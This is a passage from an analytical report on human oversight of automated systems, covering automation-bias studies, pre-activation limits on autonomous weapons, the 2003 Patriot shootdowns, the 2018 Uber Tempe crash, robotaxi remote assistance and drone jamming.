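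Some participants also saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. When these agreed, people followed the overall advice more, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not predict whether the advice was right. When the assessments conflicted, people's decisions did not change.

An explanation is more useful if it makes the advice easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while links to sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If the software draws a box around a suspected bleed, a radiologist can easily check that part of the scan. A paragraph on why the software considers a bleed likely takes her longer to read and may contain nothing she can check.

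General warnings about reliability have had mixed results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The West Point cadets did respond to such information, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public sample barely distinguished between the two.

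Warnings about a specific case have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

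This approach requires running three more models on every case, and the benefit may be smaller in practice for two reasons. Half the test cases contained errors, so even indiscriminate suspicion would have raised scores. Other models may also spot a deliberately planted error more easily than a mistake they are all prone to, so the light could be green when the physician most needs a warning.

Having the person decide first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who decided first scored 82%, while those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the clinicians who decided first did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. Among participants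 who followed the instructions, those who decided first also took about a minute and a half longer per case.

Despite this result, deciding first may still help people resist wrong advice. The AI in the trial was usually right, which favoured any arrangement that brought clinicians closer to its answer. In the two aircraft experiments, participants always answered before they saw the advice, and they followed wrong advice much less often than Dratsch's radiologists did. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this difference would be expected if people tend to defend an answer they have already given.

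When clinicians decide first, their answers can also influence the AI's. In 48% of the sampled cases where clinicians entered their diagnoses before the AI produced its list, the supposedly independent list included all of their diagnoses. When the AI produced its list first, it included all of them in 3% of cases. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the clinician's answer from the software until the software has produced its own.

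Forced delays are a form of cognitive forcing, a group of measures that make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by withholding the AI's suggestion for a while. Mishra and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that these measures reduce overreliance but demand more effort. A delay also takes the same time whether the AI is right or wrong. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 200 scans would add 100 minutes to a radiologist's day, and the pauses would help only if she spent them examining the scans rather than waiting for them to end.

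Training alone has not been enough. The 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores by 14 points. The course may have prevented a larger loss, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The West Point results are more encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of training either. Cadets study military technology and AI, but they were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds, while the public sample scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets' advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways that a survey does not record.

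What people practise may matter more than how long they train. The radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which taught them to trust the system. Practising on a system's known errors would teach people where it is unreliable.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that Dratsch proposed making users feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment did not test this. The effect probably depends on what people have to account for. Having to justify every override may deter a radiologist from intervening, but having to account for missed cancers, regardless of the software's output, would give her a reason to look for them.

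### From the laboratory to the job

Many of these participants were trained professionals, so inexperience alone cannot explain their errors. Their error rates are harder to apply to real use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that Dratsch and colleagues measured reactions to a simulated product, not to a tool in clinical use. Their system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the language models in the two trials with planted errors were wrong in half. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong so often, so errors in real use should be rarer. Users would then have fewer chances to follow an error, but also less reason to stay alert.

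Test cases also differ from ordinary practice in other ways. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas almost all women in ordinary screening are healthy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases. A doctor with a patient in the room may discover a model's mistake by asking another question or ordering a test, but she may also be interrupted, tired or behind schedule, which could make her more likely to miss it.

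The cadets were not yet officers. They risked nothing by misidentifying an aircraft, and their reward for finishing the survey was a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Real stakes could make people more careful, but stress can also make their judgement worse, as it did for the crew of the Vincennes. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because the cadets never had to act without a prompt. It gives some reason to think that soldiers can learn to resist wrong advice about a clearly visible aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence about an officer who approves targets for hours from intelligence that she cannot check herself.

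People add most where they are better at the task than the machine, as with the bird photographs, or have information that it lacks. A radiologist who knows that a patient had surgery last week can explain a shadow that the software must interpret without that context. People may also add value when the work is open-ended. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, combining people and AI produced a small gain on tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), though this could be due to chance, and a loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). Much of oversight consists of choices of the second kind, such as whether to approve or reject.

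Another possibility is to divide the work between the person and the AI instead of having both judge every case. In more than 95% of the arrangements that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. These showed a small average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87).

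## Limiting what the system may do before it is switched on

People can divide work with a machine by time as well as by task. They decide beforehand where, when, for how long and against what it may act, and the machine then works within those limits without further approval. Such limits matter most when nobody will supervise each action, or when a supervisor would probably miss the errors.

### Cars and medical devices

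A driverless car has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times of day that its makers designed it to handle. A robotaxi might serve only the mapped part of one city and stay off the road in heavy snow. If snow starts to fall during a trip, the car has to detect that it is leaving its domain and pull over.

The equivalent for a medical device is its indications for use, which specify the patients, conditions and equipment it is meant for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its indications limited it to one model of camera and to people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and had not already been diagnosed with such damage. A photograph does not show whether a patient has been diagnosed before, so the clinic's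 staff had to enforce the limit on earlier diagnoses.

Both software and people have to enforce a weapon's limits. Software can keep the weapon inside a set of map coordinates, but somebody has to find out whether civilians are there. Unlike a robotaxi, a weapon also faces an opponent who may try to lure it into conditions outside its limits.

A weapon in flight cannot pull over like a car if something goes wrong. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) describes fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, return to a chosen area or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its limits. The idea dates back to at least 1907, when a convention required naval contact mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

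### What each limit does

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it. The officer's judgement about the valley must therefore cover every strike the weapon might make until the search ends, including any that result from changes she could reasonably foresee. Limits set before activation reduce the possible strikes to a number she can consider.

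Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement on the draft CCW text, lists limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. It also calls for assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.

Limiting the type of target reduces the risk that something civilian will trigger the weapon. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signature. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile based on an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and course, but the trucks of fleeing civilians will match a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over.

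A smaller area contains fewer things that the weapon could mistake for a target, and the officer can survey it more thoroughly beforehand. She can also exclude places within it, such as a school or a hospital.

A time limit reduces the risk that the system will act on outdated information. If refugees enter a valley ninety minutes after a search begins, a one-hour limit will already have ended the search. The area must be limited too, because a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes. According to Scharre (2023), the US directive on autonomous weapons originally required only a time limit, and the Pentagon added a geographic one in 2023. Another update was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

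Limiting the number of engagements keeps the weapon from repeating a mistake. Software that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably mistake the next one too, but if the weapon has to stop after one strike, the officer can check the result before she authorises another. The Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that states can agree on a numerical limit. The ICRC notes that the treaty exempts a weapon from its ban only if it carries no more than nine explosive submunitions, each designed to find and strike a single object, and meets certain other conditions.

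Keeping civilians out of the area reduces the number of people an error can harm. At sea and in the air, forces can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft away. On land they can use fences, signs and voice warnings, but the history of landmines suggests these may not be enough. States agreed in 1996 on fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active, but a year later most of them decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned the weapons. A commander who relies on an exclusion zone therefore needs evidence that people have left and are staying out.

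The ban on changing mission parameters without human involvement protects all the other limits. If the weapon finds no tanks and its software adds lorries to the target profile or searches for another half hour, the officer's judgement no longer applies to what the weapon is doing. The ICRC has the same concern about machine learning that alters how a weapon functions after activation.

### How much area and time matter

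A simple formula shows the effect of limiting area and duration:

Expected wrongful engagements = area × time × rate of civilian vehicles × chance of a false match

Suppose that three civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon wrongly matches 2% of those it encounters to its target profile. If it searches 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes, it will encounter 30 civilian vehicles and attack 0.6 of them on average. If it searches 2 square kilometres for 5 minutes, it will encounter 0.5 and attack 0.01 on average. Assuming vehicles arrive independently, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 45% for the first search and 1% for the second.

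The short search also finds fewer tanks. If tanks appear as evenly as civilian vehicles do, both counts fall sixtyfold, and the weapon still hits as many civilian vehicles per tank. A smaller area improves that ratio only if the officer has good reason to expect tanks there. Narrowing the target profile or keeping civilians away can improve it in any area.

The formula assumes that vehicles arrive at a steady rate, that the weapon assesses each one once, that every false match leads to an attack, and that the error rate measured in tests also holds in the valley. It leaves out vehicles already there when the search begins. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

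| Situation | 20 km² for 30 minutes | 2 km² for 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Five parked civilian vehicles per km² at the start | 2.6 | 0.21 |
| An evacuation raises traffic to 60 vehicles per km² per hour | 12 | 0.2 |
| Enemy deception raises the false-match rate to 50% | 15 | 0.25 |

Tight limits reduce the danger in every row, but in the changed situations even the short search is at least twenty times as dangerous as the officer calculated. Shortening the search does little about parked cars, because the weapon may assess them in the first few minutes. Deception is harder to allow for than traffic because the enemy can choose the error rate, for example by fitting civilian vehicles with heat sources that resemble a tank's engine. Snow, smoke or dusk could also change the error rate.

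Clustering can make the outcome much worse without changing the average. If the valley is empty on nine days out of ten and a convoy of 300 civilian vehicles drives through during the search on the tenth, the average is still 30 vehicles and 0.6 wrongful attacks per long search, but the expected number of wrongful attacks on the day of the convoy is six. A limit of one engagement would reduce that number to one, whereas with steady traffic it would only lower the average from 0.6 to about 0.45.

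Even an accurate figure of 0.01 would not be enough to decide whether the officer may launch. The formula counts a bus with forty passengers as one vehicle and leaves out bystanders. An army that used the weapon a thousand times within the tight limits could also expect about ten wrongful attacks.

### Guns that defend ships and bases

Armies and navies have the most experience with narrow limits in short-range defence. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships, uses radar to detect fast incoming objects and shoots at them without human permission (Defense One, 2025). *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, reports that Phalanx and the land-based Skyshield can fire within seconds of detecting a target once someone has activated this automatic mode.

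Almost every term in the formula is small for a gun like Phalanx on the open sea. Its range is short, its crew can switch off the automatic mode once the threat has passed, and few civilian objects fly toward a warship at missile speed. Defense One notes that harm to bystanders in open water is unlikely but possible.

Apart from landmines, existing autonomous weapons typically operate under such limits. According to the ICRC, forces typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.

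Limiting a defensive weapon to missiles does not protect an aircraft that its computer mistakes for one. Patriot has a much longer range than a ship's gun, and in 2003 it was defending airspace full of friendly aircraft. In the first of the two friendly-fire incidents that Hawley describes, its computer classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.

The same problem could arise as automatic guns move ashore to stop drones. Defense One reports that autonomy is spreading to land-based drone defence and mentions a new US Marine Corps system. A gun that is acceptable on a destroyer may have to fire over houses when it guards a base near a town, and police or delivery drones may be flying nearby. Its record at sea is weak evidence of how it would perform there, so the military would have to set its limits again.

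### Loitering munitions

The weapon over the valley is a loitering munition, a drone with an explosive charge that can circle over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Unlike a ship's gun, a loitering munition travels to places its users may never have seen, and it may search among civilians for a target whose location nobody knows.

A time limit is also less effective when the weapon has to travel far. A weapon that flies 200 kilometres at 180 km/h arrives more than an hour after launch, so even a five-minute search relies on information that is over an hour old, unless someone updates it during the flight. The officer should therefore count the time from her last reliable observation of the area, not from the start of the search.

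Some loitering munitions are easier to confine to a narrow set of targets than others. A munition that homes in on the signal of a military air-defence radar has a distinctive target that few civilian objects resemble, but one that uses a camera to look for lorries will find similar civilian vehicles on any road.

There is little evidence that such weapons already attack people unsupervised. In 2020 SIPRI called loitering munitions the only real form of offensive autonomous weapon in use, and found that most were intended to operate under human supervision. According to the Washington research centre CEPA, a UN panel could not provide evidence for the well-known claim that a Turkish Kargu drone attacked autonomously in Libya. The drone's manufacturer says that an operator must authorise each engagement, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. CEPA also reports that a growing number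 of weapons, including loitering munitions, use onboard computer vision, so the technical obstacles to unsupervised use are shrinking.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object to relying on control at the planning stage, an approach they attribute to the Netherlands. It helps little in dynamic targeting, where forces pursue targets that turn up during a mission, and they consider it deeply problematic when civilians are present. They also doubt that one rule can suit both a weapon searching a populated area and a gun defending against rockets.

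SIPRI likewise concludes that a mobile weapon may need controls beyond limits on area and time. It accepts that some weapons aimed at objects could operate without live supervision, but only in narrow circumstances where the limits and the surroundings make the user certain enough that no protected person is at risk. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the officer should choose limits she would accept with no supervision.

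### Which targets to permit

The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and banning those that target people, because a target's status can change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, so a target profile cannot be used to detect the change. A warship does not change status in this way. Earlier CCW drafts included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

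People's status can change within seconds, and the signs are ambiguous. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one preparing to shoulder it. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it only as a wish to negotiate. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he wants to profit from them but loses it while he is acting to help the enemy, and a sensor cannot detect his motive.

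The proposed restriction would not entirely remove these problems. A tank still matches the profile if its crew climbs out with their hands up. A wrecked tank may also match it while villagers strip it for metal, although destroying it again would bring no military advantage. Limiting targets to tanks makes such errors rarer, but the officer still needs the other limits.

Military critics can reply that rigid limits sometimes cause deaths. If the rule forbids an autonomous weapon to attack lorries bringing ammunition to the front, because lorries are not military by nature, the commander may shell the road instead and kill more civilians. They can make the same objection about defence. A boat packed with explosives and speeding towards a destroyer is a military objective only because of its use, so the rule would apparently forbid the ship's gun to fire at it automatically.

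The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* responds to the claim about precision by pointing out that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence about any particular weapon, because those conflicts also involved many other weapons and decisions. The relevant comparison is between that weapon and what the commander would otherwise use.

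That comparison still supports the ICRC's position in many cases. A guided missile can hit the lorry just as precisely after a person has chosen it, so the commander does not need the weapon to select its own target. Precision also does not correct a false match, since a weapon that mistakes a bus for an ammunition lorry will hit the bus. The argument for autonomy is stronger if jamming prevents anyone from guiding the weapon and shelling is the only alternative. Even then, the army would have to show that the weapon's false matches would kill fewer civilians than the shells.

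The defensive argument depends on how much time the crew has. A boat at 40 knots needs about four minutes to cover five kilometres, which is usually enough for someone to decide whether to fire. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the same distance in about 17 seconds, but it is military by nature, so the rule would permit automatic fire. The restriction would weaken the defence more against a fast attack by objects that are not clearly military, such as a swarm of converted hobby drones.

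A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require the least change where armies already leave the decision to fire to a person. In 2020 SIPRI found that robotic sentry guns detected intruders automatically but left that decision to a person. A gun that fires automatically on a fenced border strip is a harder case. An army can switch it off more easily than it can clear a minefield, but civilians' safety still depends on the fence, and fences did not keep civilians safe from mines.

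## Giving operators the information, time and means to intervene

Limits set before launch cannot cover every change, so an operator may still have to call off a strike already under way. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the machine then has to respond before the harm occurs. The intervention fails if any of these steps fails or takes too long.

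### The time budget

These steps happen one after another, so their durations add up:

Video delay + noticing + judging + sending the command + machine's response ≤ time available

Suppose the munition over the valley finds a vehicle and begins a 12-second dive at it. The officer sees the picture 1 second late. She takes 3 seconds to notice that the vehicle looks odd and 5 more to judge that it is a bus, and her abort command takes 2 seconds to reach the munition. That leaves 1 second for the munition to turn away.

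| Situation | Time available | Time used before the munition responds | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 s | 11 s | 1 s |
| A slower link adds 1 second each way | 12 s | 13 s | None; 1 s too late |
| The officer first spends 5 seconds on another munition's alert | 12 s | 16 s | None; 4 s too late |
| The munition shows her the target for 10 seconds before it dives | 22 s | 11 s | 11 s |

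Even the original case is less safe than it looks, because reaction times vary. If the munition needs the whole remaining second to turn, there is enough time only when the officer reacts at average speed or faster, so the command may come too late in about half of all dives. Designers should therefore use the reaction times of slow but competent officers under a realistic workload.

Faster electronics could save at most the 3 seconds the link takes. The officer needs most of her 8 seconds to tell a bus from a troop carrier, so rushing her would cause other mistakes. Showing her the target earlier helps more, although a tank might escape in the extra 10 seconds.

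### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator can have enough time to intervene and still lack the information to use it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and killed the two men in a Tornado that was descending towards its base.

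The crew had noticed the track and could have held fire, but they misidentified it. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

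The missing reply also misled them, because Patriot used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that some failures of this kind may not show in the cockpit. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. In the control station, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder therefore looked much like an enemy missile.

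Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, which means that the procedures allowed the error.

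In the F-18 shootdown eleven days later, the display showed a ballistic missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary, one battery reported the track and the command centre also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery detected the track and concluded that the missile was aimed at that battery. Each report increased confidence in the others. The article does not give the time the operators had to decide.

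Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. If each independently mistakes one aircraft in 100 for a missile, both will misidentify the same aircraft only once in 10,000 cases. If the same interference or software rule misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence. A display that counts confirmations should therefore also show whether they come from different kinds of sensor.

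Accounts of the final step differ. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, so the operators did what they intended but misunderstood the situation. According to Hawley, the director meant only to ready the launchers, in which case they misunderstood the situation and also did not intend the launch.

The causes long predated the invasion. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. Designers also paid little attention to whether people could perform the tasks that the automation left them.

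Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement, arguing that the malfunction resulted from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The Tornado inquiry partly supports this, because the overly broad criteria were in the software. But it also lists firing doctrine and training as contributory factors, and a crew trained to question the symbol might have waited.

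Similar errors still occur. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that in December 2024 a US warship shot down one friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

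| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
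| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond. This operator was streaming a video and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her.

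The design then left the operator almost no way to recover. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, but gave no alert while the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Uber suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but she got no signal when that second began, and the alert came too late for anyone to react.

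Reclassification also kept the software itself from detecting the danger. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement, so it often treated her as stationary and outside the car's path. It could predict that somebody might cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

The software also did not brake hard once it recognised the emergency. Uber had limited automated braking to 0.71 g, although the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the limit could not prevent a collision, the system was designed not to apply even the permitted maximum to soften the impact, and instead relied on the operator to do so.

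The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in automated mode. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in a British closed-course test the standard car also avoided a crash dummy or slowed down considerably. Bainbridge wanted this kind of automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds.

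Uber later kept Volvo's braking switched on, let its own software brake to reduce an impact, and gradually removed the one-second suppression. It also added a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. These changes addressed both the operator's inattention and Uber's reliance on her as the last safeguard.

### Designing what the overseer sees

A label such as "missile" gives an overseer the computer's conclusion without the evidence needed to check it. In the Tornado case, a better display would have shown the battery's crew the track's speed and descent, the criteria it met and the kinds of friendly aircraft that could also meet them. It would also have shown that the battery lacked one set of identification codes, so that the crew could give less weight to the lack of an identification reply. An overseer with one minute to decide can't use a long list, so designers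 should choose the few facts most likely to change the overseer's mind.

When the software is uncertain about what an object is, a warning that it keeps changing the object's label is easier to act on than a confidence score, because it shows the operator where to look. In Tempe, an "unidentified object ahead" alert 3.8 seconds before impact would have left the operator at least 1.8 seconds to look up and brake hard, based on the NTSB's estimate of the latest moment for stopping the car.

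Such alerts would also go off for many harmless objects. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the invasion, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would produce about 41 false warnings alongside the nine real ones. At one error in 10,000, it would still produce about four. The real risk was harder to control than these figures suggest, because as many as 60 Patriot units could observe the same aircraft, and each observation was another chance for error.

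Raising the alarm threshold reduces false warnings but may also suppress the warning of a real missile. All nine missile engagements were successes or probable successes, so the automation worked against the threat it was meant for. The Board nevertheless considered the largely automatic protocol a poor match for airspace with so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

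Setting a lower threshold for alerting the operator than for taking action can ease the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. A soft tone that makes a driver look at the road does little harm if it is a false alarm, so it can sound early. Hard braking should require stronger evidence because braking in error can cause a crash. Even the tone should not sound too often, because a driver who hears it every minute will learn to ignore it.

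The display must also show the system's current mode where the overseer gives the order. This might have prevented the unintended launch in Hawley's account of the F-18 shootdown. A button's label could describe its actual effect, such as "Ready launchers: missiles will fire at this track". Separate commands for readying and firing would be safer, because they would help prevent an unintended launch even if the overseer misread the screen.

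The link's delay also affects whether the officer's silence should count as approval. If the munition dives unless she objects, her objection can arrive too late to save the people on the bus. If it circles until she approves, a tank may escape during the delay. For the munition, silence should therefore mean refusal, unless the commander can show that losing a target would lead to greater harm.

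### Where a stop can lead

A stop command helps only if the machine has a safe state that it can reach in time. The recruitment program's rejections can wait, as long as someone handles them before applicants miss a deadline. Choosing a safe state is harder for a machine that is already moving.

| System | What a stop can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | Hold all unsent decisions | People lose a job or a payment while they wait |
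| Car in traffic | Pull over, or stop in the lane if it cannot | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Munition searching an area | Circle, fly to a safe area or return | Its fuel runs out before someone decides |
| Munition in a dive | Turn towards empty ground or disarm | It is too low to turn, or the impact kills someone anyway |
| Interceptor missile in flight | Destroy itself | Debris falls on people below |

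Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request for help goes unanswered. Several car companies described similar fallbacks. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that these fallbacks assume a vehicle can reach the roadside without help. A blocked shoulder or a failed sensor could make that impossible, so a company should test the fallback in the conditions that cause vehicles to ask for help.

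Some companies have tools for a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. Waymo's tool can prompt a car to move at 2 mph from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, but by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. According to Tesla's letter, the company's remote operators may take direct control as a last resort if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

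A weapon in flight can reach a point after which it can no longer be aborted safely. If the diving munition needs 4 seconds to turn clear, the officer in the earlier example needs 15 seconds in total and has only 12. Her abort button would still light up and send a command, but too late to save anyone. The display should count down to the last moment when an abort would work. Before launch, while she still has time to check that the ground is empty, she should choose where the munition will go if she aborts the dive.

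### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies take most of the time pressure off their assistants by leaving collision avoidance to the car. Waymo told the senator in its letter that advice usually arrives within seconds and that the car keeps driving in the meantime. Cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. Assistants may confirm that a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle.

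Waymo's figures for February 2026 were about 70 assistants and 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. Aurora and Tesla disclosed where their assistants work but not their number. No Waymo assistant has to watch 43 cars, which would be alarming. Whether 70 are enough depends on how long each answer takes and on how often requests for help come in, which the companies keep secret.

How often cars ask for help affects how many assistants are needed. If every car asked twice an hour and each request took 30 seconds, 50 assistants would be kept busy. At three requests an hour, 75 would be needed, and the queue would grow. Demand can also suddenly rise far above the average. If a power cut darkened a city's traffic lights and 300 cars asked for help at once, and each answer took 10 seconds, some cars would wait about 40 seconds before anyone looked at their request.

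Markey's office focuses on the delay in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility reported up to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst, while Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no standard or research has set a limit for remote advice.

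Connection delay matters more when an operator drives a car remotely than when they only advise it. At 10 mph, a remotely driven car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which could be enough to hit someone beside it. When a remote assistant takes 5 seconds to answer a car's question, a half-second round trip adds little to the wait. However fast the connection is, the street may have changed by the time the answer arrives, so the car has to check the advice against what its sensors detect then.

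The office also asked whether a slow connection had given outdated information to the assistant in the Austin school bus case. A delay seems unlikely to explain the assistant's wrong answer, since the assistant was in Michigan and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car passed.

Companies could reduce this risk by choosing a default for each kind of question. The car's software can reasonably keep deciding whether a plastic bag is safe to drive over. But when the question is whether a school bus is loading children, the car should stay where it is until the evidence is clear, because waiting does little harm and a mistake could kill a child. The car could also require a second person to confirm an answer that contradicts flashing lights its cameras have detected.

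### When jamming cuts the link

Enemy jamming often deprives drone pilots in Ukraine of the means to intervene. They steer small attack drones by live video, and jamming can cut the link during the final approach. Some drones can now finish the attack without the link. The pilot marks a target while the video still works, and onboard software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it.

If a pilot marks a lorry from 500 metres away, a drone flying at 100 km/h will hit it 18 seconds later. If jamming cuts the link just after the pilot marks the target, a family could climb into the lorry and the pilot could neither see them nor stop the attack. The pilot's judgement would still be fairly recent when the drone hits, however, and people who fire unguided shells cannot intervene after launch either.

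The danger grows if the software loses the lorry behind trees and then locks onto another one that the pilot did not choose. A drone that can only follow the marked target probably falls outside the CCW experts' characterization of an autonomous weapon, because a person selected that target. A drone that can search for a replacement comes much closer to meeting it, even if the pilot never meant to use that ability. An army should therefore find out what the drone does when it loses its target as well as when it loses its link.

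If the drone always aborted when it lost its link, the enemy could defeat every attack with a jammer, but if it always continued, the pilot couldn't stop it during jamming. An army could let the drone continue only towards a target the pilot had already marked, and only for a short period, such as 20 seconds. After that, or if the software lost the target, the drone would disarm and come down in an area the pilot had judged empty.

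Both sides in Ukraine also use drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The fibre lets the pilot see the target and turn the drone away until almost the moment of impact. But it limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so these drones still need a rule for what to do when the link fails.

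## Testing the system and its overseers before deployment

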